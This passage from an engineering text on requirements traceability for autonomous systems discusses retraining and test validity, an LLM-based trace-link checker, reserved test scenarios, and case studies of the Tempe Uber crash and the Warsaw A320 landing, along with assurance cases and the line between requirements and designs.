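| Learned model that detects people | Every behaviour that uses its detections | Repeat all the tests of those behaviours, including rare situations |
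| Simulator | Every result obtained with it | Compare it with field data again, then rerun the affected tests |

The Department of Defense suggests isolating safety-critical software, such as flight control, from the rest, so that a change to non-critical software needs only limited tests. Testing can't be limited in this way within a learned model, because retraining can alter its response to inputs that nobody meant to affect. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that rapid configuration changes and a model's dependence on its training data make it hard to generalise from particular tests. Strictly, no earlier trials count towards the 299,600 that a new sign detector needs. A company that retrains every week can repeat the simulated trials but not the field trials, so it needs an argument for why the old field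 results still apply.

Evidence can go out of date even when the software stays the same. The Department of Defense gives the example of a GPS-navigated aircraft meant for surveillance in a minor conflict that is then needed in a major one, where GPS is unavailable. Another example is a ground vehicle built for American roads that has to drive in the United Kingdom. A company that rechecks its traceability links only when it releases new software would miss both changes.

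A system that keeps learning in service changes without a new release, so the Department of Defense regards its test results as a snapshot. The Department gives the hypothetical example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and then learns to avoid brown surfaces, which might help in a wood but cause problems on a dirt road. If the vehicle's owners adopt this behavior as a requirement, it should last only until the vehicle leaves the wood or can tell branches from soil. The record needs to include this end condition next to the version number. Otherwise, testers may keep failing vehicles for driving on drivable soil after the requirement should have ended.

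What a vehicle learns during months on ordinary roads may also overwrite its training for rare but important situations. Service data will contain few of those situations, so testers have to recreate them deliberately.

### Keeping the links correct

All of this depends on people keeping links up to date by hand, and people make mistakes. Niu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *TVR*, studied the links in one car project. The requirements concerned fault codes, which a car sets when, for example, a control unit stops receiving an expected message. Engineers had connected 1,320 stakeholder requirements to 48 system requirements with 2,132 links. Two of the researchers checked every link and found 219 of them, about one in ten, invalid.

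Niu and colleagues then built a tool, also called TVR, that does this checking with a large language model. For each link, the tool finds the three valid and three invalid links most similar to it among those that people have already checked. It gives these to the model as examples and asks whether the system requirement covers the message or signal in the stakeholder requirement. They compared the tool with simpler ways of using the same model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024), with a measure of text similarity called SentenceBERT, and with an earlier method called LiSSA.

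| Method | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Share of invalid links caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "valid" (calculated) | 89.7% | 47.3% | 0% |
| LiSSA, better of two prompts | 74.8% | 53.8% | 30.1% |
| SentenceBERT | 86.3% | 57.8% | 20.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no examples | 79.6% | 58.8% | 44.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 16 fixed examples | 97.5% | 92.8% | 87.8% |
| TVR | 98.9% | 96.7% | 93.1% |
| TVR, unfamiliar wording | 97.1% | 90.9% | 74.9% |

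Accuracy overstates performance here because a program that approves every link scores almost 90%. Macro-F1 is fairer because it gives valid and invalid links equal weight. TVR does much better than LiSSA and SentenceBERT, but neither of those had labelled examples to learn from. Sixteen fixed examples produce most of the improvement, and choosing similar ones for each case adds about four points of macro-F1.

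The last row of the table matters most to a company whose engineers write requirements in several styles. The researchers sorted the stakeholder requirements into four kinds of wording and tested TVR on each kind with examples only from the other three. TVR then missed a quarter of the invalid links.

TVR also looked for links that engineers had left out. It proposed 502 new links from the 1,919 possible pairs that remained after filtering, and people confirmed 429 (85.5%) of them. At least 18% of the valid links had therefore been missing from the engineers' records. In all 73 wrong proposals, the model mistook a message in the trigger condition for the message that the requirement was about. Niu and colleagues did not measure how many missing links TVR overlooked.

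Comparing the two methods' judgments could help a person decide which links to review. TVR misjudged 24 existing links and SentenceBERT misjudged 292, with no overlap, so a person who reviewed only the 316 links on which they disagreed, 15% of the total, would have found every mistake by either method. That is probably too optimistic for a new project, because the researchers chose SentenceBERT's cut-off when they already had the correct answers.

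The evidence comes from one project with rather repetitive requirements. Newer language models may well do better, as Niu and colleagues expect. But TVR checks only whether two requirements concern the same message or signal, so even a perfect score would not show that a requirement serves the driver.

### Continuous testing and reserved tests

The Department of Defense recommends continuous testing, in which a team starts testing at the earliest stage and repeats automated tests as the system changes. If a change to the drone's camera software delays its detection of people by half a second, a nightly simulation can reveal the delay the next morning, while the engineer still remembers what she changed. A team that tests twice a year would have to search through months of changes to find the cause.

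The people tuning the system see the same tests again and again, which can distort the results even if nobody cheats. Suppose a drone lands within 3 m only 90% of the time, and the criterion requires it to do so in at least 95 of 100 test landings. It has about a 6% chance of passing by luck. If engineers test twenty equally good versions and the results are independent, there is about a 70% chance that at least one passes. The team will naturally keep the version that passed, but that version still has only about a 6% chance of passing on a hundred new landings.

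Reserved test scenarios address this problem. The team tunes the drone on one set of scenarios, and evaluators judge the chosen version on another set that the team has not seen. For AI components, the Department of Defense asks for regularly updated test data that is separate from the training and tuning data.

Reserved tests take work to create and keep secret, though, and each one loses value with use. When the drone fails in a reserved garden with a washing line, the engineers need to know about the washing line to fix the fault, and after that the garden is a practice scenario. Replacing scenarios also makes it harder to compare this year's drone with last year's, unless evaluators keep some old scenarios for that purpose.

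A team could also leave the drone as it is and lower the threshold from 95 to 90. Fixing the threshold before the results arrive prevents this, but the original number may have been a poor guess. In that case, a rigid rule would reject useful drones or admit bad ones. If someone with the authority changes the threshold, the record should keep the old one and the reason for the change, and show the results under both thresholds.

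Testing a requirement of 99.999% takes 299,600 secret scenarios per release, too many to write by hand, so evaluators can have a program generate them at random after the engineers have frozen the software. This prevents the engineers from tuning the system to particular scenarios, but over many releases they may still tune it to the simulator itself, so some of the reserved tests have to take place outdoors.

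## Why the chain breaks at the level of behaviour

Keeping a test scenario secret achieves little if nobody can say what the system should do in it, as with the delivery drone and the inflatable toy. Most of the difficulty in tracing requirements for autonomous systems is in specifying this behaviour, the level between the system's purpose and the workings of its parts.

### Three levels of test oracle

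Tate and colleagues, whose truck at the stop sign showed how engineers divide a requirement among components, distinguish three levels of test oracle.

| Level | What the oracle checks | Example for a driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| Mission success | Whether the system does its job safely | It obeys traffic laws and causes no accidents |
| Adequacy of the design | Whether this is the right design to produce the behaviour people need | It does not hesitate too long before pulling out |
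| Correct implementation | Whether the engineers built what they designed | The voltage on a circuit stays within its range |

The top level is fairly easy to write because it comes straight from what the public wants. The bottom level is easy for the car's own engineers, who know what each circuit and algorithm should do. For the middle level, Tate and colleagues ask what good driving looks like. Does the car hesitate too long at a stop sign or a green light? Does it choose routes with too many left turns at busy times? Does it speed up and slow down in a way that makes passengers uncomfortable?

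None of these is a mission requirement. A car that waits fifteen seconds at every junction still arrives, breaks no law and hurts nobody. A design specification cannot settle them either. If the engineers programmed the car to wait for an eight-second gap in traffic and it does so perfectly, the implementation is correct, but eight seconds may be far too cautious for a busy road. To judge that, an evaluator has to look at the whole junction and consider which gaps a competent driver would have taken, and may need an expert's opinion.

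Tate and colleagues call the middle-level behaviours design-dependent, which seems only partly right. Anyone can ask whether a car hesitates too long, even if a person is driving. But the quantity an engineer would measure inside the car to explain the hesitation does depend on the design. A limit on the eight-second gap would be a design requirement, a statement of how the car must work, and would make no sense for a car without that setting.

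They expect middle-level oracles to be the hardest to write and the most useful as evidence. In 2016, they found that most development projects neither specified behaviour at this level nor had instruments to record it.

Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, explain why tests of mission success cannot replace these oracles. If a machine responds badly, the result alone does not show whether it misperceived its surroundings, reasoned badly, selected the wrong action or had a faulty sensor. For example, they did not yet have enough details to tell whether a fatal crash involving an Uber test vehicle, then still under investigation, came from a hardware failure, a software defect or a deliberate design choice.

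### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test vehicle killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she walked her bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. Uber had built the vehicle by adding its own sensors and software to a Volvo XC90. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, used data recorded by the car to reconstruct the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

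The software classified each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other". It predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of that class. It normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a lane the goal of following the lane. It assigned no goal to an "other" object and treated it as stationary. It assigned no explicit goal to a pedestrian unless she was near a crosswalk. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions.

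NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document from the same investigation, concludes that the design did not include "a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". This is a little too strong on its own, because the same document explains that the software could predict such a pedestrian's path from her measured speed as long as it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, but it never classified this woman as one.

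| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
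| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software planned to steer round the pedestrian 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible. Avoiding her would then have taken a manoeuvre that exceeded Uber's limits, which were 7 m/s² for deceleration and 5 m/s³ for jerk, the rate of change of deceleration.

Uber had programmed the car to delay braking for one second in such an emergency, while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. The company feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The car did not alert the operator when that second began. When it ended, braking within the limits could not prevent a collision, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe, and it hit the woman at 39 mph.

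A rough calculation suggests that the earlier predictions mattered more than the lost second. Under the jerk limit, the brakes need 1.4 seconds to build up to full deceleration. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. At 2.5 seconds before impact, it was about 48 m away and needed about 42 m to stop within the same limits, so it could just have stopped in time. At that moment, the software classified her as a bicycle and predicted that she would stay in the next lane.

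An oracle for correct implementation would have found little wrong, because the car reported no sensor or system failures and held off braking for one second, as designed. Uber's earlier crash record gave little warning either. Its test vehicles had been in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car, usually from behind. An evaluator might have wondered whether the Uber cars braked when following drivers did not expect it, but a count of crashes cannot answer that middle-level question.

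The design evidently did not follow from a behaviour requirement like this one: when a person is crossing the road on foot, at a crosswalk or anywhere else, the car must allow for the possibility that she will continue into its path, and slow down in time to let her pass. A tester who knew nothing about classes and goals could derive trials from that requirement, such as pushing a dummy with a bicycle across a test track at night, then a dummy with a pram.

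There was also no requirement that the car warn the operator early enough for her to act, even though Uber relied on her to deal with emergencies. The car's alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than either omission, as the probable cause. She was looking at her phone, and the NTSB judged that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors, and also found that Uber had not adequately managed the known limits of its software. Unlike a human driver's blind spot, those limits affected more than one car, because the rest of Uber's Volvo XC90 test fleet ran the same system.

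### Why nobody can simply add the missing line

A requirement about pedestrians is harder to write before a crash has shown the need for it, because somebody has to think of the situation and decide on the right action, which depends on the context. *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (Salem, Nolte et al., 2024) considers a pedestrian who starts to cross the road near a marked crossing but not on it. It may be reasonable to assume that an adult will wait for the car to pass, but a child might step out, believing they have right of way. The car's passengers may want it to stop only if a collision is imminent, while people on foot may want it to slow down early. If the requirement is only "yield to pedestrians near a crossing", whoever writes the code has to decide how the car should handle these differences.

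Components that work well alone can also interact badly, as the packages-by-air drone with its two licensed algorithms showed. The Tempe car is a real example. It came with Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which Uber and Volvo considered incompatible with Uber's software, according to NTSB. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies, and the brake module had no way of choosing between two braking commands. The car therefore switched off Volvo's system whenever Uber's software was driving. An engineer could trace every requirement of either system without discovering the conflict, which arises only when both are running. After the crash, Uber moved its radar to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system takes priority.

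A similar interaction occurred inside Uber's software, which discarded an object's history when its classification changed. Frequent reclassification or lost history may do little harm alone, but in Tempe the two together left the car without a usable prediction for several seconds.

Learned components cause a different problem. In conventional software, an engineer can link a requirement to recognise people in wheelchairs to the code that does it. With a neural network, the engineer can link the requirement to training images of wheelchairs and to tests with wheelchairs, but not to any particular part of the network, because training adjusts a great many numbers together and the same numbers help to recognise wheelchairs, prams and bicycles. Sparrow and colleagues note that people generally cannot understand software of this kind by following it line by line. Nor can anyone trace backward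 from a part of the network to the requirement it serves, so the usual way of finding unrequested additions no longer works.

A component that keeps learning in service can also drift away from requirements it once met, like the hypothetical vehicle that learned to avoid brown surfaces. Tate and colleagues warn that an enemy could deliberately train a system to behave badly while little is at stake, then exploit that behaviour later. One safeguard they propose is an oracle that checks the learning process itself. The numbers inside a learning algorithm should settle over time, and if they keep oscillating, the oracle should report a fault even if the system's choices have been reasonable so far.

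Finally, some requirements are statistical, so a single test cannot show whether the system meets them. Tate and colleagues expect many limits on autonomous systems to take this form, such as a requirement to stay inside a safe zone with very high probability. Suppose the delivery drone may stray from its flight corridor on at most one flight in 1,000. A single flight neither violates nor satisfies this requirement, whether or not the drone strays.

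Testers have to judge the whole campaign. In 10,000 independent flights, four excursions or fewer would support the claim with 95% confidence. Sixteen or more would be fairly strong evidence against it, because a drone that exactly met the limit would have that many only about one time in twenty. Five to fifteen would be inconclusive. A matrix that lists "pass" or "fail" beside each flight has no place for this verdict, so the trace link has to lead to the whole campaign, including how the testers chose the flights.

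Similarly, one long wait at a junction may be prudent, but long waits at a third of all junctions suggest that the car is badly tuned.

### From a traffic law to a manoeuvre

Salem and colleagues propose Semantic Norm Behavior Analysis, a method for writing middle-level requirements so that the reasons behind them stay visible. It separates what people expect of a car in general, where expectations may be vague or may conflict, from what the car should do in a specific scenario. Developers have to resolve the conflicts when they apply the general expectations to a scenario, and the method requires them to write down the assumptions they use.

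They demonstrate it with a car approaching a pedestrian crossing in a German town. Their inputs are section 26 of the German Road Traffic Regulation and its administrative guideline. Under section 26, a driver must let pedestrians cross if they foreseeably intend to use the crossing. The guideline explains which road markings and signs make a crossing valid.

In the first step, the developers analyse these texts as a German lawyer would analyse a case. They ask what duties the driver has in the scenario, define the legal terms, apply the definitions to the scenario and state the result. The phrase "foreseeably intend" needs interpretation, so they write down the assumption that a pedestrian who is close to the crossing intends to use it.

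In the second step, they turn the analysis into two ontologies. An ontology is a vocabulary of things and relations in a form from which a program can draw conclusions. One ontology covers the surroundings, such as lanes, signs and pedestrians. The other covers behaviour, and includes a grid of zones around the car, the relevant facts and the possible manoeuvres. The developers then add rules to connect them. In simplified form, the rules for the crossing are:

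1. If the road markings of a crossing are in the zone ahead, the car must register them.
2. If the car has registered the markings and the blue sign and is near the crossing, there is a valid crossing.
3. If there is a valid crossing and a pedestrian is near it, the pedestrian intends to cross.
4. If a pedestrian intends to cross, the car must keep its lane and stop.

In the third step, a program called a reasoner checks the rules for contradictions and works out which manoeuvres they permit. Experts then judge whether the result meets the requirements of the law and the people affected.

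In Salem and colleagues' first scenario, a pedestrian is about to walk straight onto the crossing. The reasoner derives that stopping before the crossing is the only compliant manoeuvre. An engineer can trace that conclusion back through the rules to the assumption about the pedestrian's intention, and from there to section 26.

The second scenario moves the pedestrian to the pavement between the car and the crossing, and he walks into the road from there. The reasoner now concludes that the car should keep its lane and its speed, and the car hits him.

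The written legal analysis concluded that the driver must stop in both scenarios, and it counted the pedestrian as near the crossing wherever he stood. The rules, however, defined "near" as one zone of the grid, and the second pedestrian was standing outside it. The delivery drone's "in hand" similarly became "within 3 m of an agreed spot". The reasoner detected no fault because the rules were consistent with each other.

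Salem and colleagues repaired the rule by removing the exact location, so that a pedestrian somewhere on the pavement is enough. They cite German court decisions that allowed people, in some cases, to cross outside the markings. Under the repaired rule, the car stops in both scenarios, but it also stops for everyone standing on the pavement near a crossing, including someone waiting for a friend. They suggest adding the pedestrian's posture as a condition, which would require another round of interpretation.

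This evaluation is slight. The developers of the method applied it to two scenarios that they had modelled by hand, and judged the results themselves. They ran no vehicle, did not compare the method with another on the same task, and leave open whether it would scale to the thousands of scenarios that a real car needs. The example does show that a recorded assumption helps people find the faulty step. Once the car had hit the pedestrian in the modelled scenario, the developers knew which line to change and could see what they would give up by changing it.

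Experts still have to use their judgement to choose the sources, interpret vague terms, settle conflicts and notice situations that nobody has modelled. Salem and colleagues do not claim that a formal specification guarantees legal compliance, and they note that German legal scholars do not generally accept the formalisation of law.

Traffic law is also only one source of requirements. According to the NTSB, the woman in Tempe broke Arizona law by crossing where she did. Developers who derived a car's duties only from right-of-way rules could have omitted the duty to avoid hitting her. The public needs protection from being hit regardless of who has right of way, so that need has to be treated as a separate source of requirements.

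### Arguing for a link

Engineers can check some trace links by calculation, as with the ranges in the truck's dependency table, but they cannot calculate whether a car will yield to people who cross in unexpected places. Sparrow and colleagues doubt that even statistical sampling can settle such questions, because testers do not know how often each combination of circumstances will occur.

They recommend building an argument from all the available evidence, and cite precedents. US forces field systems containing explosives after analysis has put the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million, or even one in ten million, although nobody could run enough tests to demonstrate a rate that low. Comparable procedures exist for aviation and medical devices.

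An assurance case is a written argument of this kind. It states a *claim* about the system, the *evidence* for it, and an *argument* for why the evidence supports the claim. Large claims rest on smaller ones, so a case is usually shaped like a tree. The example here is based on Uber's changes after the Tempe crash, but its wording is invented.

| Part of the case | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | On a one-mile test loop in Pittsburgh, at up to 25 mph, the car yields to people who cross away from a crosswalk |
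| Argument | The car yields if it recognises such people early, keeps track of their movement and brakes in time |
| Evidence | In a simulation with the sensor data from Tempe, the new software recognises the pedestrian 88 m away and starts braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact |

The NTSB reports that Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes. Uber also removed the one-second delay and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. The company then ran the simulation itself and gave the NTSB the results.

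A *defeater* is a reason to doubt some part of the case. A rebutting defeater suggests that the claim is false. If the car failed to yield to a dummy with a pram on the Pittsburgh loop, the claim could not stand as written. An undercutting defeater weakens the evidence for the claim without suggesting that the claim is false. Uber's engineers changed the software after studying this crash, so success in a simulation of it is weak evidence that the car would yield to a person in a wheelchair on another street.

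When somebody raises a defeater, the engineers can look for new evidence, such as trials in unseen scenarios. They can also narrow the claim, perhaps to pedestrians with bicycles, or record the defeater as an open doubt. Whichever they choose, they need to review every larger claim that rests on this one, as they would if a requirement had changed.

An assurance case can include evidence beyond a list of passed tests. Tate and colleagues would count a long record of steady improvement, acceptable behaviour in conditions outside those of earlier tests, and a history of successful repairs. How often a repair removes one fault without causing others suggests how well the engineers understand their system.

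Uber reported that removing the one-second delay had not led to more hard braking for false alarms at speeds up to 25 mph. This supports the claim about the Pittsburgh loop. Extending the claim to 45 mph, the top speed of the Tempe tests, would face a defeater, because Uber had introduced the delay for a system that it tested at those speeds, and its report on false alarms covered only testing at up to 25 mph.

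The people who write an assurance case usually want it to succeed, and they may not search hard for defeaters, or reasons to doubt it. A case with no recorded defeaters could be sound, or it could be unchallenged. The record should therefore show who looked for defeaters, what they tried and whether they answer to the designers.

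## Telling a requirement from a design

Anyone who judges a system against its requirements has to separate the entries that state what the system must achieve from those that describe how one team chose to achieve it. A delivery drone that lands on a person has failed its users, but one that detects people with radar when its requirements document calls for a camera may only have a different, and possibly better, design.

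### Performance and detail specifications

The US military standard MIL-STD-961E, which Middleton quotes, defines two kinds of specification. A *performance specification* gives the required results, the environment the item must work in, the interfaces it must fit and the criteria for verifying compliance, but leaves the method to the supplier. A *detail specification* prescribes the method, such as which materials to use or how to build the item.

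A performance specification for the drone might require packages to land within 3 m of the agreed spot in at least 95 of 100 trials, by day or night, in winds up to 12 m/s. A detail specification might require six rotors, a carbon-fibre frame and a downward-facing camera. The health service would want a detail specification when ordering spare rotor blades, because even a better blade is useless if it doesn't fit. The US Defense Department generally prefers performance specifications for whole systems, which leave contractors free to offer better solutions. Middleton considers detail specifications not very applicable to autonomous systems at present.

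The definitions work well for classifying documents but less well for single sentences. For example, "The drone shall find 99% of the people in its camera images" has a result and a threshold, and a tester could verify it, but it also assumes a camera, which is a design choice.

### Domain knowledge, specification and requirement

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave a more exact account in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). Zave recalls that one of the puzzles behind their work was implementation bias, in which the description of a problem already favours one solution. Their answer was to describe only the environment, meaning the part of the world that matters to the project. They distinguished three kinds of statement:

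- *R*, the requirement, is what customers want to be true of the world because of the machine.
- *K*, the domain knowledge, is what is true of the world whether or not anybody builds the machine.
- *S*, the specification, is what the machine must do, in terms of signals it can receive and things it can control.

The three have to fit together like this:

*K*, *S* ⊢ *R*

The symbol ⊢ means "entails", so whenever *K* and *S* are both true, *R* must be true. *K* and *S* must also be consistent, because anything follows from a contradiction. "Specification" has a narrower meaning here than in a contract, and covers only what happens at the boundary between the machine and the world.

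The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary based on the paper, separates the statements by grammatical mood. *K* is in the indicative, the mood of facts, while *R* and *S* are in the optative, the mood of wishes. Engineers can check *K*, unlike *R* and *S*, by observation, often before they have built anything.

For the drone, *R* is that patients have their medicine in hand within two hours. *S* is, roughly, that the drone sets the package down in time and within 3 m of the agreed spot. *R* follows from *S* only if *K* includes the assumption that patients can walk out and fetch the package, which is false for the half who are bedridden.

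A design describes what happens inside the machine, which the specification *S* leaves out. Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo illustrate the difference with a keyboard. The specification is that the letter K appears on the screen when somebody presses the K key. How the computer does this is the design. The key press produces a character code, which the computer looks up in a table of letter shapes. A typist can see the letter but not the table. The same slides give two requirements for a park, that nobody should enter without paying and that anyone who has paid should be allowed in. Neither mentions a turnstile, so an attendant with tickets could also meet them.

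### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. One of the two pilots and one of the 64 passengers died. The official accident report, which the University of Bielefeld (1996) republished online, describes three systems that slow the aircraft on the ground: spoilers, which are wing panels that reduce lift; reversers, which turn the engines' thrust forwards; and wheel brakes.

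Using full spoilers or reverse thrust in flight could crash an aircraft, so its computers must first establish that it has landed. They cannot sense a runway, so the designers had them infer landing from the load on the landing gear and the speed of the wheels.

| System | What the computers had to sense first |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | At least 6,300 kg on each main leg, or wheel speed above 72 knots on both |
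| Thrust reversers | At least 6,300 kg on each main leg |
| Wheel brakes, in their normal mode | Wheel speed on both main legs above 80% of a computed reference speed |

The report's narrative also attaches the 72 knots to the brakes, but its description of the braking system rules that out.

The brakes show the logic most clearly. If "fast enough" stands for more than 80% of the reference speed on both legs, the three statements for a landing are:

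- *R*: the brakes work if and only if the aircraft is on the runway.
- *K*: the aircraft is on the runway if and only if its wheels are turning fast enough.
- *S*: the brakes work if and only if the wheels are turning fast enough.

*S* mentions only wheels and brakes, so a programmer can implement it. Under *K*, "the wheels are turning fast enough" is true if and only if "the aircraft is on the runway" is true, so replacing the first phrase with the second in *S* gives *R*.

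The pilot flew the approach faster than usual because the crew ahead had reported wind shear, a sudden change in the wind. He was following the flight manual, according to the University of Bielefeld's *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*. The right landing gear touched down 770 m past the start of the runway, and the left touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 m. The spoilers and reversers came on only then, and the brakes took about four seconds more. The extra speed had kept a good deal of lift on the wings, so little weight pressed on the wheels. The tyres slid on the water and did not spin up, according to the University of Bielefeld.

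| Statement | During those last four seconds |
|---|---|
| *K*: on the runway if and only if the wheels turn fast enough | False, because the aircraft was on the runway with its wheels turning too slowly |
| *S*: brakes work if and only if the wheels turn fast enough | True, because the wheels were too slow and the brakes stayed off |
| *R*: brakes work if and only if the aircraft is on the runway | False, because it was on the runway without brakes |

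The software did exactly what *S* required. At a ground speed of about 154 knots, an aircraft covers roughly 300 m of runway in four seconds, and this one was still moving at 72 knots when it reached the end.

The nine seconds before that are harder to classify, because only one leg was down. One pilot evidently thought they had landed, since he tried the brakes at the first touch. A designer worried about spoilers opening during a bounce might say they had not. *R* doesn't determine which view is right until somebody defines "on the runway". The false *K* was also only part of the cause of the accident. The aircraft began its landing about 20 knots too fast for its weight and with a tailwind, three of its four main tyres were badly worn, and the water made the brakes less effective even after they came on.

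### What a false assumption does to a test

A tester who spins the wheels on a rig and watches the brakes respond is testing *S*, and would not notice if *K* were false. A tester whose simulator always spins the wheels up at touchdown would not notice either, because *K* is built into the simulator.

Because *K* and *S* together entail *R*, *R* can fail only when at least one of them does. This limits the chance of failure:

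P(*R* fails) ≤ P(*K* fails) + P(*S* fails)

Suppose the software breaks *S* on one landing in a million, but *K* is false on one in a thousand. Further work on the software can then remove at most a thousandth of the total on the right. The hundreds of thousands of trials needed to support a figure like 99.999% are worth running only if somebody has examined *K* with comparable care.

*From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde's personal account of Jackson's contributions, treats questioning the assumptions as part of working out a specification. A simple way to do so is to negate each assumption and look for a situation that fits. A pilot asked how an aircraft could be on the runway with its wheels hardly turning would probably think of standing water or ice within a minute. The wheels could perhaps also turn fast in the air just after a bounce. Mars Polar Lander's engineers could have asked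 what besides the ground might make a leg sensor register a touchdown.

The person who knows the answer is often not the person writing the software. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a research survey, lists transferring knowledge from domain experts to software engineers among the main challenges. Another is that domains change, so a *K* that was true when first checked may need checking again.

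### The rival-design test

The Department of Defense's ideal is that an outside company could build an acceptable system from the requirements alone. This suggests a quick way to tell whether a sentence states a requirement or a design, which is to ask whether a competent rival could satisfy it with a system that works differently inside. The first two statements below concern Middleton's formation-keeping ground vehicle, which also jams enemy equipment. The third describes Uber's repair after the Tempe crash, and the fourth describes a rule for US military systems.

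| Statement | Could the rival satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| The vehicle shall keep 400 to 800 m to the side of the nearest friendly vehicle | Yes, with satellite navigation, radar or cameras |
| The vehicle shall calculate the threat range to each friendly position | Only if its software calculates such ranges |
| The car shall keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes | Only if its software classifies objects |
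| The system shall have open, non-proprietary interfaces between its major components | Only if it gives up a tightly integrated design |

Middleton offers the line about threat ranges as part of an effective requirement, and it is clear and checkable. But it prescribes an internal step in the software. The result the army wants appears just above it in his list: the vehicle must jam a threat when friendly forces come within 130% of the threat's stated range. A tester can check that from outside by moving a mock radar closer and recording when the jamming starts. A rival whose software had learned when to jam without calculating a distance might pass. If testers want the calculated ranges to diagnose failures, that is a fair reason to require them, and the record should state that reason.

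The spacing rule passes the test for navigation, but it depends on how powerful the jammer is. A rival design with a more powerful jammer might protect the force better from 1,200 m to the side. Middleton's own measure of effectiveness would show this, because it compares the vehicle's position with the best position for electronic warfare. An evaluator therefore has to imagine rival designs that differ in each major part, and she may get the wrong answer if she doesn't think of one that matters. She is likely to do better if she has seen more than one design.

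Uber's repair is a sensible instruction to Uber's engineers, but a car that tracks every moving object without classifying it has no classification to change. Such a car could still allow for a pedestrian continuing into its path.

The fourth statement is the hardest to classify as a requirement or a design. US law requires the Defense Department to use a modular open systems approach, in which major components connect through open standards and the government owns the interfaces. A rival with a single tightly integrated program would break this rule even if its aircraft flew better. The Department lists limits on "system design uniqueness and potential efficiency" among the approach's drawbacks. But the approach also serves needs that no flight test can measure: the Department wants to replace a component without replacing the aircraft, compare competing suppliers and reuse its test instruments.

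Safety can also make a particular method a requirement, as when a drone's emergency stop must cut power through a circuit that bypasses the main computer. Interoperability can too, as when every drone in an area must announce its position in the same message format. So when a sentence fails the rival test, a reviewer also needs to ask who would lose what if a supplier got the same results with another method. The Department would lose its freedom to change suppliers if the interface were proprietary. If the software never calculated a threat range, it is hard to name anyone who would lose something except the tester, who might be satisfied with another kind of record.

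Official rules do not always prescribe a method. ISO 21448, a safety standard for automated driving, requires developers to look for hazards in the behaviour they have specified, but Salem and colleagues point out that it does not prescribe how to specify that behaviour.

### How a feature turns into a need

The test gives different answers at different levels. A boat might meet the patients' needs, but it cannot satisfy "the drone shall carry 2 kg". Once the health service has chosen a drone, that choice is fixed for everyone who works on the details, and it creates further requirements. A *derived requirement* is one that follows from an earlier requirement or design decision rather than directly from a user. If the team chooses an ordinary camera to detect people, the drone needs a lamp at night, and the lamp needs a larger battery. A drone with a thermal camera does not need the lamp.

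Derived requirements are necessary and mostly harmless while their origin is visible. Suppose the prototype's camera needs five seconds of steady hovering to check a garden for people. The engineers call this pause "the scan". Nurses, managers and testers soon use the word too, since the prototype is the only delivery drone they have seen. An engineer writes that the drone shall complete a scan at 10 m before it descends, and notes the camera's limits as the reason.

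A year later, after the engineer has left, somebody copies the requirements into a new tool that has no field for the reasons behind them. When the health service invites other companies to bid, a manager sees the scan listed between the wind limit and the 3 m rule, worded with the same "shall", and assumes that patients need it.

One bidder's drone monitors the garden by radar throughout its descent. It would detect a child who ran out after the required five seconds, but it fails the requirement and every test derived from it because it performs no scan. The bidder must either add an unnecessary hover or lose the contract.

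Such lines can come from existing practice as well as from a prototype. The Department of Defense warns that stakeholders often don't notice when they are prescribing how to do a task based on how it is done now, and that the best way for an autonomous system to do it may be very different from a person's. A van driver rings the bell and waits, so a requirement might specify that the drone sound a chime and hover for two minutes, when a text message ten minutes before arrival could serve the patient better. Similarly, drivers check their mirrors before changing lanes, but a car with sensors on every side doesn't need a requirement about mirrors.

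The warning doesn't always apply, because other people sometimes rely on a system doing things the way a human would. A self-driving car could approach a crossing at full speed, brake hard at the last safe moment and still stop in time, but a pedestrian at the kerb couldn't know that it would. If the car slowed down early, as a considerate driver does, she could see that it was going to stop. The Department allows for such cases by advising writers to focus on what the system should do unless the method is also a clear requirement.

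### The intertwining objection

All this assumes that people can tell requirements from designs during a project. In *On the Inevitable Intertwining of Specification and Implementation* (1982), William Swartout and Robert Balzer argued that the two cannot be developed separately. Bashar Nuseibeh recommended developing a system's requirements together with its architecture, the arrangement of its main parts, in *Weaving Together Requirements and Architectures* (2001).

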